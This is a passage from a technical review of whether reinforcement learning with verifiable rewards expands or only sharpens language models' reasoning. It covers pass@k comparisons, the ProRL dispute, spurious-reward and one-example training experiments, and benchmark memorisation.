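Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, study training without an outside verifier, using the base model's log-probability for a response as the reward. Putting that reward into the formula gives π* proportional to q^(1+β), which is the target distribution of power sampling with α = 1 + β. They call a model sharpened if, on nearly all prompts, it puts nearly all its probability on the base model's most likely response.

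The number of samples needed depends on a coverage coefficient, the average over prompts of 1/q(y*), where y* is that most likely response. (This differs from coverage in the sense of problems solved.) If y* has a probability of one in 1,000 on every prompt, the coefficient is 1,000. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any method that can only sample responses and see their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to this coefficient. Sampling many responses, keeping the most likely one and fine-tuning on it comes close to that minimum if the model can represent the distribution of the selected responses.

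The guarantee for reinforcement learning has more conditions. The most likely response must be more probable than any other by a fixed margin, and no model that training might choose can differ too much from the base model. A version of reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can avoid depending on coverage if the set of possible models has enough structure. None of these results concerns correctness, so they support claims of better reasoning only where the most likely response tends to be right.

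Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, return to an outside reward. Their coverage coefficient is the largest factor by which the optimum π* raises the probability of any response, which is 25 in the worked example. They prove that, in the worst case, an algorithm must either check a sizeable fraction of all possible responses or draw a number of samples at least on the order of this coefficient, up to a limit that grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. An algorithm that explores well can need far fewer rewards than samples, but it still needs the samples to find responses worth checking.

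The proof assumes that training adjusts only a final linear layer over fixed features, that this layer can express the optimum, and that the algorithm can access the model only by sampling from it. The bound also applies when the algorithm samples from updated models, so drawing fresh rollouts doesn't avoid it. Exploring token by token can avoid it, under a further assumption about the form of the optimum. If a solution has ten tokens and the base model gives each correct token a probability of 10%, the relevant factor falls from about ten billion to about ten.

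Foster and colleagues' hard case has only one prompt, with one hidden good response, so it leaves open whether practice on easier prompts could help.

### Practice on one problem changes others

The KL optimum is calculated as if each problem had its own adjustable distribution. A real model uses the same weights for every problem, so an update from one also affects how it solves others. In the earlier calculation for STaR's addition experiment, the model initially solves five-digit sums about once in 100,000 attempts. Groups of 64 rollouts on those sums would almost never include a success, and without one they would supply no signal. Practice on two-digit sums alone could raise the model's success rate on five-digit sums to about 6%, whereas reweighting a five-digit sum by the factor of 49 would raise it to only 0.05%.

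The most serious gap in the reweighting argument is that it treats each problem separately. A model uses the same weights for every problem, so training on some problems can teach it to solve others it has never solved. How much the training carries over has to be measured, because the formula describes only a single problem.

*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) analyses a simplified model that shares its parameters across prompts and trains without a KL penalty. At each step of a solution, the model chooses one of a fixed set of skills. Whether training makes a choice more common depends on the task-advantage ratio, which is the chance of final success when the model makes that choice divided by the chance when it doesn't. If the right choice leads to success 3% of the time and the alternatives 1% of the time, the ratio is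 3 and training makes the right choice more common.

When the right choice at every step is sufficiently more likely to lead to success than the alternatives, training finds the correct sequence in a number of updates proportional to the square of the sequence's length. But a weak base model may make so many mistakes after a right choice that a shortcut succeeds more often. If the right choice succeeds 1% of the time and the shortcut 5%, training suppresses the right choice, and Barzilai and colleagues prove that training can settle on a wrong sequence even for very simple problems. Their model has every individual skill from the beginning, so the result is about learning to combine skills and doesn't show that RLVR can create new ones.

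### Fresh rollouts from a changing model

The factor of 49 can also apply more than once. *DeepSeekMath* describes an iterative version of GRPO that periodically makes the current model the new reference, so the penalty no longer keeps the model close to the original. If each round reached its optimum with a factor of 49, a solution with a probability of one in a million would rise to 0.005%, 0.24%, 10.5% and then 85% after four rounds. The early rounds would need very many rollouts to find it, so in practice compounding helps most with solutions that are rare but more common than one in a million.

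*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, repeated rounds of an idealised GRPO with a fixed reference model converge to a success rate above the reference model's.

Repeated sampling can also remove solutions. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the ideal update again preserves the relative odds of correct solutions, but sampling noise disturbs them. If two correct solutions are equally likely but one happens to appear more often in a batch, the update favours it, and the next batch will probably contain more of it. Huang, Yan and colleagues prove, under a condition on the shape of the updates, that this noise reduces the variety of the model's outputs on average, even when every sample gets the same reward. Variety also fell when they gave every sample a reward of −1, which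 might be expected to spread probability out.

### Training without the KL penalty

Many recipes drop the penalty, which leaves average reward as the only objective. A model that produces ten different correct solutions then scores the same as one that always repeats a single correct solution. Which kind of model results depends on the path training takes, and plain gradient steps favour solutions that are already common.

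In a toy model with one adjustable score per solution, two correct solutions start with probabilities of 1.5% and 0.5%, and a single wrong one starts at 98%. The average update to each correct solution's score is proportional to its current probability, so the more likely one's score rises three times as fast at first, and the gap widens. If the steps are small, the two solutions reach about 46.7% and 3.3% by the time their combined probability is 50%. The ratio between them has then grown from 3:1 to about 14:1, whereas the KL optimum leaves it unchanged.

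*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise traces the narrowing to the average-reward objective, while the KL penalty only works against the narrowing. In a simplified setting in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), however, one large reinforcement learning step gives all the correct answers to a question nearly equal probability. The KL penalty also offers some protection against an unreliable verifier. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), training on noisy rewards without the penalty drives a model to be either entirely correct or entirely incorrect, while any penalty makes it settle in between.

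### Penalising wrong attempts

When an update makes a wrong solution less likely, some of the lost probability goes to solutions the model hasn't tried. Suppose three approaches to a problem have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and the model samples the first and fails. In the toy model with one score per solution, a moderate penalty might cut the first to 88.2% and raise the others to 10.7% and 1.09%. Most of the lost probability goes to the second approach because it was already more likely than the third, so repeated penalties lead the model to try alternatives roughly in order of their original probability.

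This could in principle bring out a correct approach before the model has ever sampled it. But GRPO penalises a failure only when another rollout in the group succeeds. When every attempt at a problem fails, all the advantages are zero, so the common wrong approaches keep their probability unless training on other problems changes it.

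## Whether the base model catches up when given many attempts

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 1%. After RLVR, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Training therefore raises pass@1 from 15.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model is nearly certain to solve the first and has a 92% chance of solving the second. Its pass@256 is about 96%, while the trained model's is 50%. The trained model is ahead for up to seven attempts and behind from eight onwards.

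Crossing curves of this kind are the best-known evidence that RLVR only sharpens a base model, but they don't settle the matter, because an average can fall even when the model improves on some problems. Suppose the test had two more problems, one where training also lowers the success rate from 1% to 0% and one where it raises the rate from 0% to 100%. The base model's pass@256 would then be 71% and the trained model's would still be 50%, although the trained model could solve a problem that the base model never solved.

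### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared many pairs of models this way. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and the Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to versions that another group had trained with GRPO on the GSM8K and MATH training problems, using correct answers as the only reward. The tests ranged from GSM8K to the 2024 AIME and included Minerva, a set of 272 problems with a good deal of physics. They also tested two stronger trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, on the AIME. The comparisons also covered programming models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images. Neither starting model for programming was a pure base model, since one already followed instructions and the other was a distilled version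 of DeepSeek-R1.

Each base model and its trained counterpart received the same prompt, without worked examples. If anything, the lack of examples favored the trained models, because base models often format their answers badly without them. Both models sampled at a temperature of 0.6 from the most likely tokens that together held 95% of the probability, and in mathematics they could write up to 16,384 tokens. Yue and colleagues drew 128 samples per problem on most mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 on the AIME and AMC.

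The trained models were ahead at one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then passed them. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by roughly 9 percentage points, or about 25 problems, at 128 attempts. On the AIME, the stronger trained models led by nearly 30 points at one attempt and still fell behind. For one pair of models on Minerva, Yue and colleagues also plotted how often each model solved each problem. Training increased the number of problems with success rates near 100%, reduced the number with rates of 10% or 20%, and increased the number with a rate of zero, much as in the two-problem example.

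The differences were much smaller in a more controlled experiment from the same paper. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with six algorithms, using 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. They tested the resulting models on another 821 Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500.

| Training | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
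| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| PPO | 26.8% | 69.2% | 75.2% | 97.2% |
| ReMax | 23.8% | 67.5% | 73.5% | 96.6% |
| RLOO | 28.1% | 69.2% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0% | 69.7% | 75.4% | 96.8% |
| DAPO | 26.5% | 67.0% | 75.6% | 96.4% |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

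With 256 attempts, three of the six algorithms matched or slightly beat the base model on Omni-MATH, and all six beat it on MATH-500 (counting GRPO at 150 steps). Most of these gaps amount to a handful of problems. Longer training brought a clear loss, with GRPO's pass@256 on Omni-MATH falling by 4.4 points between steps 150 and 450 while its pass@1 rose by 3.2. So RLVR doesn't automatically reduce coverage, and the size of any reduction seems to depend on when training stops.

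Sampling 32 rollouts per problem during training instead of 8 raised pass@128 slightly. Adding a small KL penalty barely changed pass@1 but greatly lowered pass@128, even though the ideal KL-penalised update can't reduce coverage. Yue and colleagues also raised the trained model's temperature until its token choices were as random as the base model's. This helped a little, but the base model still did better, so lower randomness explains only part of the loss of coverage.

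### Whether the base model already had the solutions

Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning is "bounded by" that of their base models. Their most direct evidence is the lists of problems each model solved. A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a run of about 50 problems from LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming benchmark, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model 20, including one that the starting model had missed. These lists are better evidence than the curves because they would reveal a gain that an average hides. However, they cover only about 80 problems and two pairs of models, and the one new programming problem means the bound was not exact.

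They also tested whether the base model would have written the trained model's solutions. The measure was perplexity,

exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})),

where x is the problem, y_t is the t-th token of the solution and T is its length. Perplexity is 1 if the model is certain of every token and 2 if every token is as uncertain as a coin toss. Yue and colleagues picked two AIME problems at random and drew 16 responses to each from both models. The base model found the trained model's responses about as predictable as the more predictable of its own.

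This result is consistent with sharpening, but it is only weak evidence for a bound. It covers only two problems, and perplexity averages over tokens, so it can hide one very unlikely step. Suppose the base model gives one token in a 1,000-token solution a probability of one in a million. That token raises the perplexity by only 1.4%, but the base model would produce it only about once in a million tries.

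Yue and colleagues read solutions by hand to check whether the base model had only been guessing. On GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, the base model had at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For the AIME, they removed 12 problems whose answers the base model could sometimes guess without reasoning. Among the hardest of the remaining problems, the base model had a sound solution to five of six, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model to four of six. On the image problems, each model had a sound solution to seven of eight. These checks show that base models can reason their way to some answers they rarely reach, but not how much of the raw curve came from guessing, partly because the AIME check left out the problems that were easiest to guess.

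One of the two base-model solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct contains arithmetic mistakes. The problem is to find how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model's method is right, but it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel when it subtracts one total from the other, so it still reaches the right answer, 73.

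### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

Wen and colleagues argue that errors of this kind undermine pass@k in mathematics. One of their examples is a problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. Qwen2.5-32B wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square and misplaced the point where its diagonals meet, but its final answer of 480 was correct, so pass@k counts the attempt as a success.

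Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, requires both the answer and the reasoning to be correct. It uses the usual estimator,

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K),

where G is the number of samples and D is the number with sound reasoning and a right answer. Suppose 20 of 1,024 samples have the right answer but only two of those have sound reasoning. Pass@100 is then 87% and CoT-Pass@100 is 19%.

Wen and colleagues had a second model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judge each solution three times because there were too many to read by hand. They reported results under three rules, which accepted a solution if any, most or all of the verdicts were favorable. If the judge wrongly approves a flawed solution 10% of the time and its errors are independent, all three verdicts will be wrong only 0.1% of the time. But the same model reading the same text will probably repeat many of its mistakes, so all three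 will be wrong more often than that. Wen and colleagues also checked by hand some cases in which pass@k was low but positive and CoT-Pass@K was zero.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-32B, a version of it trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, which also requires the reasoning to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every K up to 1,024. The gap was larger for 2025, whose problems came out after the base model's training data ended. There was little difference on MATH-500 and AMC, because the base model could solve those problems with sound reasoning given enough attempts. Training did not improve results on Minerva, which Wen and colleagues attribute to the training set having only whole-number answers and no physics.

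The AIME result is the best evidence that the base model catches up after many attempts partly through lucky answers. But it may overstate the difference in reasoning, because the judge's instructions count missing steps and incomplete justification as errors. A short solution that skips steps could fail even if its idea is right, and the base model writes much less than the trained model. In tests by Wu and colleagues, DAPO-32B averaged 6,908 tokens per AIME problem, and its base model averaged 1,247.

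The pattern also did not hold for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Further RLVR in mathematics gave it no clear advantage at large K, even on CoT-Pass@K. Wen and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned from distillation most of what RLVR could teach it. In an earlier version of the paper, they blamed the pass@k measure itself for the apparent lack of improvement from RLVR. The final version also reports gains in ordinary pass@k on programming problems, where guessing is much harder.

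Wen and colleagues' theorem that GRPO favours sound reasoning can be put in numbers. Let p be the chance that an attempt at a problem has sound reasoning. Let α be the chance of a right answer after sound reasoning, and β the chance after unsound reasoning. The main assumption is that α is greater than β. With a large group of rollouts, some right and some wrong, the average GRPO advantage is

(1 − p)(α − β)/σ for sound reasoning, and

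−p(α − β)/σ for unsound reasoning,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The first is positive and the second negative. With p = 10%, α = 90% and β = 5%, the advantages are about 2.2 and −0.25. If a model makes so many slips that a guess succeeds more often than careful work, α is less than β and training favours the guess.

The theorem gives the direction of training on one problem and doesn't guarantee that the improvement carries over to others. It is also compatible with the sharpening account, since sound reasoning has to appear among the rollouts before training can reinforce it. Progress can also stop early. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model's answers to most training questions were almost always right after 400 steps, which left GRPO with very few wrong answers to compare with the right ones. Yet for a typical question in this group, only about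 70% of the right answers came with sound reasoning.

A model may also learn to give right answers without using its written reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 40 kinds of puzzle from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated problems. To measure whether the reasoning affected the model's answer, they cut it off at each token, forced an answer and recorded how much the answer's probability changed. To test whether the reasoning was sufficient by itself, they removed the answer from it, asked another model to work out the answer with and without the question, and checked whether the two answers agreed.

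For Qwen2.5-3B, RLVR lowered the first measure on 19 of the 40 tasks and the second on 17. Where both ended up low, training the model to answer without any reasoning gave similar or better accuracy. Both measures rose reliably on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. The result shows that Wen and colleagues' assumption is likely to fail when a model's answer is fixed before it reasons. Sound and unsound reasoning then lead to the right answer about equally often, so α is close to β and the reward hardly improves the reasoning. This doesn't overturn their findings, because many of these puzzles are much easier to answer directly than an AIME problem.

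### Questions gained and lost

Wu and colleagues extended the problem-by-problem comparison to thousands of questions. They counted how many questions the starting and trained models both solved at least once, how many only the trained model solved (gained), how many only the starting model solved (lost), and how many neither solved. Most models had 4,096 or 8,192 attempts at each mathematics question and 1,024 or 2,048 at each question in other subjects, such as science, programming and factual recall. OLMo had 256 attempts per question.

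| Trained model | Both | Gained | Lost | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
| OVR-7B (images) | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |

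Every model lost more questions than it gained, but some of the differences could be due to chance. Even two identical models would differ on questions that each rarely solves, though their gains and losses would be about equal on average. Chance would almost never produce a split as uneven as 48 gained and 175 lost, but it could easily produce Phi-4's 16 and 23 or OLMo's 83 and 104. The trained models could also still solve nearly all the questions their starting models could. In the six larger comparisons, they could still solve 93% to 99%.

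ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained nine questions and lost 62 in mathematics, and gained 39 and lost 113 in other subjects. Wu and colleagues looked for a cause by measuring how predictable solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 were to the first ProRL model and to its starting model. The solutions were less predictable to the ProRL model than to its starting model on questions it had lost, and more predictable on the few it had gained. This suggests that at least some of the gains and losses came from real shifts in what the model was likely to write, rather than luck in sampling.

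Reasoning Gym tasks show how differently the two curves can behave.

| Task | Starting model, one attempt | ProRL, one attempt | Most attempts | Starting model | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring, hard | 12% | 96% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| One-dimensional pattern puzzles | 1% | 4% | 2,048 | 57% | 68% |
| BoxNet, a planning task | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
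| Leg counting | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |
| Power functions | 47% | 62% | 1,024 | 100% | 90% |

On hard graph colouring, training made a method that rarely worked succeed almost every time, but the base model could already reach every solution with enough attempts. The pattern puzzles and BoxNet are better candidates for a new ability, since ProRL still led by 11 and 15 points respectively at the largest number of attempts. Wu and colleagues suggest that training may have helped the model combine steps it could already do, or follow the required answer format more reliably.

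The family puzzles show the opposite. ProRL solved 86% of them within two attempts and still only 86% within 512, so on the others it gave wrong answers almost every time. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) plausibly attributes this to training on a small number of samples, which can commit a model to the wrong approach on problems at the edge of its ability, though the same sharpening helps on easy ones. However, the starting model's perfect score may be partly due to guessing, because two people can be related in only a limited number of ways.

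### The dispute over ProRL

The ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) team started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and trained it for much longer than usual on a mixture of subjects. To keep it exploring, they used a KL penalty and periodically replaced the reference model with the current one. They argued that this expands what a model can solve, and suggested that earlier studies had missed this expansion by training in a single subject and stopping too soon. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team found new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged some loss of pass@k.

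Wu and colleagues' counts are hard to reconcile with a broad expansion, and four of their co-authors also worked on ProRL. Part of the difference comes from how the two studies marked answers. ProRL's model had trained on Reasoning Gym problems and had learned the expected answer format, which its starting model often didn't follow. Wu and colleagues made the instructions clearer and accepted equivalent answers. For example, they removed the spaces from a palindrome written as separate letters, and accepted "561 = 3 × 11 × 17" where the answer key had only the right-hand side. Stricter marking would have counted more of the starting model's correct answers as failures and made the expansion look larger.

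The two sides also disagree about programming. Wen and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 attempts and found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B had a higher pass@k than its starting model on most versions of LiveCodeBench. Wu and colleagues gave the same two models 2,048 attempts and found practically no difference. On LiveCodeBench version 5, the trained model solved 62.5% of problems and the starting model 62.8%. The extra attempts may have closed some of the gap, and the papers may have used different problems, but neither possibility resolves the conflict.

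Further training can undo an early expansion. Wu and colleagues tracked a separate RLVR run that started from the same model as ProRL, and pass@256 on OlympiadBench fell from 88.0% to 79.7% over 300 steps. At step 30 the model had gained 13 questions and lost 22, and by step 300 it had gained 5 and lost 61. On Minerva, coverage rose slightly above its starting level during training and then fell below it. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) also describes early expansion in a trillion-parameter model. A first "discovery" phase widened the range of problems the model could solve, and a longer "sharpening" phase then refined the model within that range.

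### How losses can hide gains

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains why coverage may fall even while a model learns to solve new problems. If one of eight rollouts succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and pass@256 for that problem is already effectively 100%. More training on the problem can't raise it, but can still narrow the model's range of approaches. Most updates in ordinary RLVR go to problems like this. The argument is somewhat too strong, because a problem with a true success rate of 0.2% will also occasionally produce a success, and its pass@256 is only about 40%. Reinforcing that success could raise coverage considerably.

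Their experiments mostly support the explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training problems for 20 passes through the data. Between the 5th and 20th passes, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, but more problems stopped being solvable.

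In another run, they updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed. On difficult benchmarks, pass@256 rose above the base model's. With no correct solutions to reinforce, these updates can work only by penalising failed attempts, which standard GRPO doesn't do when a whole group fails. This is good evidence that the usual decline comes from the training recipe and not from a fixed limit of reinforcement learning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also attributes the decline to the lack of a training signal on unsolved problems, and proposes a training curriculum as the remedy.

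The effect of RLVR may also depend on the model's earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that RLVR applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model was first trained on written solutions to the same questions, RLVR raised only pass@1, perhaps because there was less left to discover. But 32 attempts are too few to rule out the base model catching up when given more.

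### What pass@k cannot decide

**The choice of k.** On the 20-vertex graph-colouring task, the starting model solved almost no problems within four attempts, 41% within 1,024 and 90% within 4,096. The model trained with ProRL solved every problem within eight. A researcher who stopped at four attempts would conclude that training had created the ability, while one who continued to 4,096 would conclude that the starting model mostly had it already. Choosing k amounts to choosing the threshold ε, and neither has a correct value.

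Evidence that the base model overtakes the trained one can also rest on very little data. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RLVR raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%, and presents this as proof that reinforcement learning doesn't expand a model's abilities. On a test with 30 problems, that drop in pass@64 would amount to one problem.

**Guessable answers.** Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that picked numbers at random would have a 64% chance of finding the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts, and a more than 99.9% chance in 8,192. Wu and colleagues found that, with 8,192 attempts, ProRL's starting model solved 93.3% of the 2024 AIME and the first ProRL model solved 83.3%. Language models don't guess evenly across the range, so random guessing can't fully explain these scores, but with this many attempts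 a correct answer alone is very weak evidence of reasoning.

**Lost diversity.** A model that gives fewer different answers also makes fewer lucky guesses, so its pass@k can fall without any loss of reasoning ability. Wu and colleagues found that answers became less varied after RLVR in every comparison, even where the model had become less certain about individual tokens. Wording can also become less varied. Zhang and colleagues found that 16 responses to an AIME problem had an average of 15.6 different openings before training and 3.2 after. A lower pass@k could mean that the model has lost a useful approach or that it has stopped trying useless ones.

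If a model fails a problem 256 times, its true success rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. The base model in the opening example solves its second problem 1% of the time, and it would fail all 256 attempts about 8% of the time. On a large benchmark, some problems will therefore look impossible before training and solvable afterwards just by luck, and others will look solvable before and impossible afterwards. If a problem goes from no successes to one, the model's success rate on it may not have changed at all. If it goes from none in 256 attempts to success in half of them, the model has certainly changed, but pass@k can't show whether training created the solution or found one that the base model would have produced once in 1,000 attempts.

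## Training with random rewards, wrong rewards or a single example

Comparing a model's scores before and after training doesn't show which part of the training raised them. Another kind of experiment keeps the training procedure but makes the reward uninformative. Suppose a program rewards each rollout on a coin flip, regardless of the model's answer. If test scores still rise, the reward can't have taught the model which solutions are right, so the gain must come from what the model had already learned or from information in the prompts.

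### Coin flips and wrong labels

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and varied only the reward. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Reward | What earns it | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True | The right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The base model's most common answer in 64 samples | 27.1 |
| Wrong label | A most common answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
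| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

On the 2024 AIME, true rewards added 15.3 points, while format, wrong-label and random rewards each added about 10. Among other model families, OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with true rewards, and random rewards either did not improve the Llama and OLMo models or made them worse.

Random rewards are a cleaner test than wrong labels, because wrong labels still carry some information. Shao and colleagues suggest that many wrong labels are close to the right answer, so they reward mostly sound work, and that a model can only match one by giving a readable final answer. Some of the labels may also be correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in verifiers, describes a study that built labels from a model's supposedly wrong answers and found that 16.4% of them were right.

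GRPO compares each rollout with its group's average, so coin flips penalise some answers as well as rewarding others. If most of the rewarded answers happen to be right, most of the penalised ones are too, and on average their effects on training cancel. The high share of right answers among those rewarded therefore can't explain why coin flips work. Shao and colleagues also varied the chance of a reward between 0.1% and 70%. The model eventually gained 15 to 20 points at every setting, but at different speeds. With no rewards, it didn't change.

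### How clipping can amplify a habit

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its MATH-500 solutions. It had no way to run the programs and wrote their output itself. When asked for the distance between two points, it wrote the output 10.816653826391969, which is correct to 14 decimal places, and then gave the exact answer, 3√13. Its solutions were right 60.9% of the time when they included Python and 28.0% of the time when they didn't.

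Training on random rewards raised the share of solutions containing Python to 95.6%. If solutions with and without Python had each stayed as accurate as before, this shift would have raised the overall score to about 59%, accounting for roughly half of the observed gain.

Shao and colleagues trace the shift to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far one batch can move a token's probability. In their set-up, the program made eight updates from each batch of rollouts. For every token, it tracked R, the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the rollout. Clipping stops a positive advantage from raising the token's probability any further once R passes 1.2, and a negative advantage from lowering it any further once R drops below 0.8.

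With coin-flip rewards, upward and downward pushes cancel while R stays between these limits. Outside them, one of the two is missing. The average push is

- +μ∇R if R < 0.8,
- 0 if R is between 0.8 and 1.2, and
- −μ∇R if R > 1.2,

where μ is a positive constant and ∇R is the change in the weights that raises the token's probability fastest. A token with probability 0.02 meets the downward push as soon as it rises above 0.024. A token with probability 0.85 would have to exceed 1.02, which is impossible, so it never meets that push. Common tokens can keep rising while rare ones can't, and the model drifts towards what it already tends to write.

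Whether the drift helps depends on how often the habit leads to correct answers. A fine-tuned version of OLMo2-7B wrote code in 98% of its solutions, but only 21% of those were correct, compared with 40% of its solutions in words.

Clipping probably contributes to the gains from random rewards, but the evidence is incomplete. Without clipping, random rewards gave no reliable gain. However, some of those runs improved a great deal by chance, so a model can evidently gain without clipping. Others avoided clipping by making only an eighth as many updates, which could also explain why they changed so little.

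Python use is also only a partial explanation. Shao and colleagues rewarded every solution that contained the word "python", and within 20 steps the model used it in over 99% of answers and scored much higher. When they instead withheld rewards from solutions with Python, the format reward no longer improved scores, but training on wrong labels raised the MATH-500 score as much as before. They think training on wrong labels may also have brought out other useful habits in the model, such as repeating itself less.

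### A low starting score

The prompt can make a base model look worse than it is. Shao and colleagues' follow-up paper, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, found that a prompt unrelated to the task raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, without any training. Training with random rewards raised the score only slightly more. In Karan and Du's experiments, lowering the sampling temperature had a similar effect on this model.

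Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that the official chat template, the standard text placed around a user's message, greatly lowered the base model's score. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score the base model had with greedy decoding and no template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu re-examined the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. They argue that a trained model should at least beat its base model when the base model is given a few worked examples in the prompt, since these require no training.

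### One training problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, kept the information in the reward but trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem. They filled every training batch with 128 copies of it and sampled eight rollouts for each copy. The model's score on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached after training on 1,209 problems.

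Training on nearly any one of the other problems they tried also raised the score by at least 30 points. In one of these problems, the task is to find the wind speed that puts a certain pressure on a sail. The last step is to find the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.70, but the answer key has 12.8. Before training, the model answered 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% of samples and 12.8 in 6.3%. Training therefore pushed the model toward a less accurate answer on a problem it could already solve, yet its score on other problems still rose.

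Accuracy on the training problem levelled off within 100 steps, but average accuracy on six benchmarks rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540. By then, the model's solutions to the training problem mixed the correct calculation with multilingual gibberish, while its solutions to test problems remained readable.

According to Wang, Yang and colleagues, all but 8.6 points of the 37.6-point rise, from 36.0% to 73.6%, came from correcting the format of the model's output, and formatting explains a similarly large part of the gain from the full training set. They also trained the model with no outcome reward, only a bonus for less predictable token choices, and it gained 27.4 points. One answer can't contain much mathematics, so the 8.6 points that formatting doesn't explain seem to have come from the model becoming more reliable at using methods it already had.

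### Memorised test problems

Wu, Zhang and colleagues propose instead that the Qwen results arose because the models had seen the tests during pretraining. They gave each model the first 60% of a problem, with no template, and checked whether greedy decoding reproduced the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
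| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen could hardly ever complete truncated problems from the two newest benchmarks, as one would expect if it had memorised the older ones. It correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. That is higher than the 49.4% it scored on the full problems with the default prompt in Shao and colleagues' experiment.

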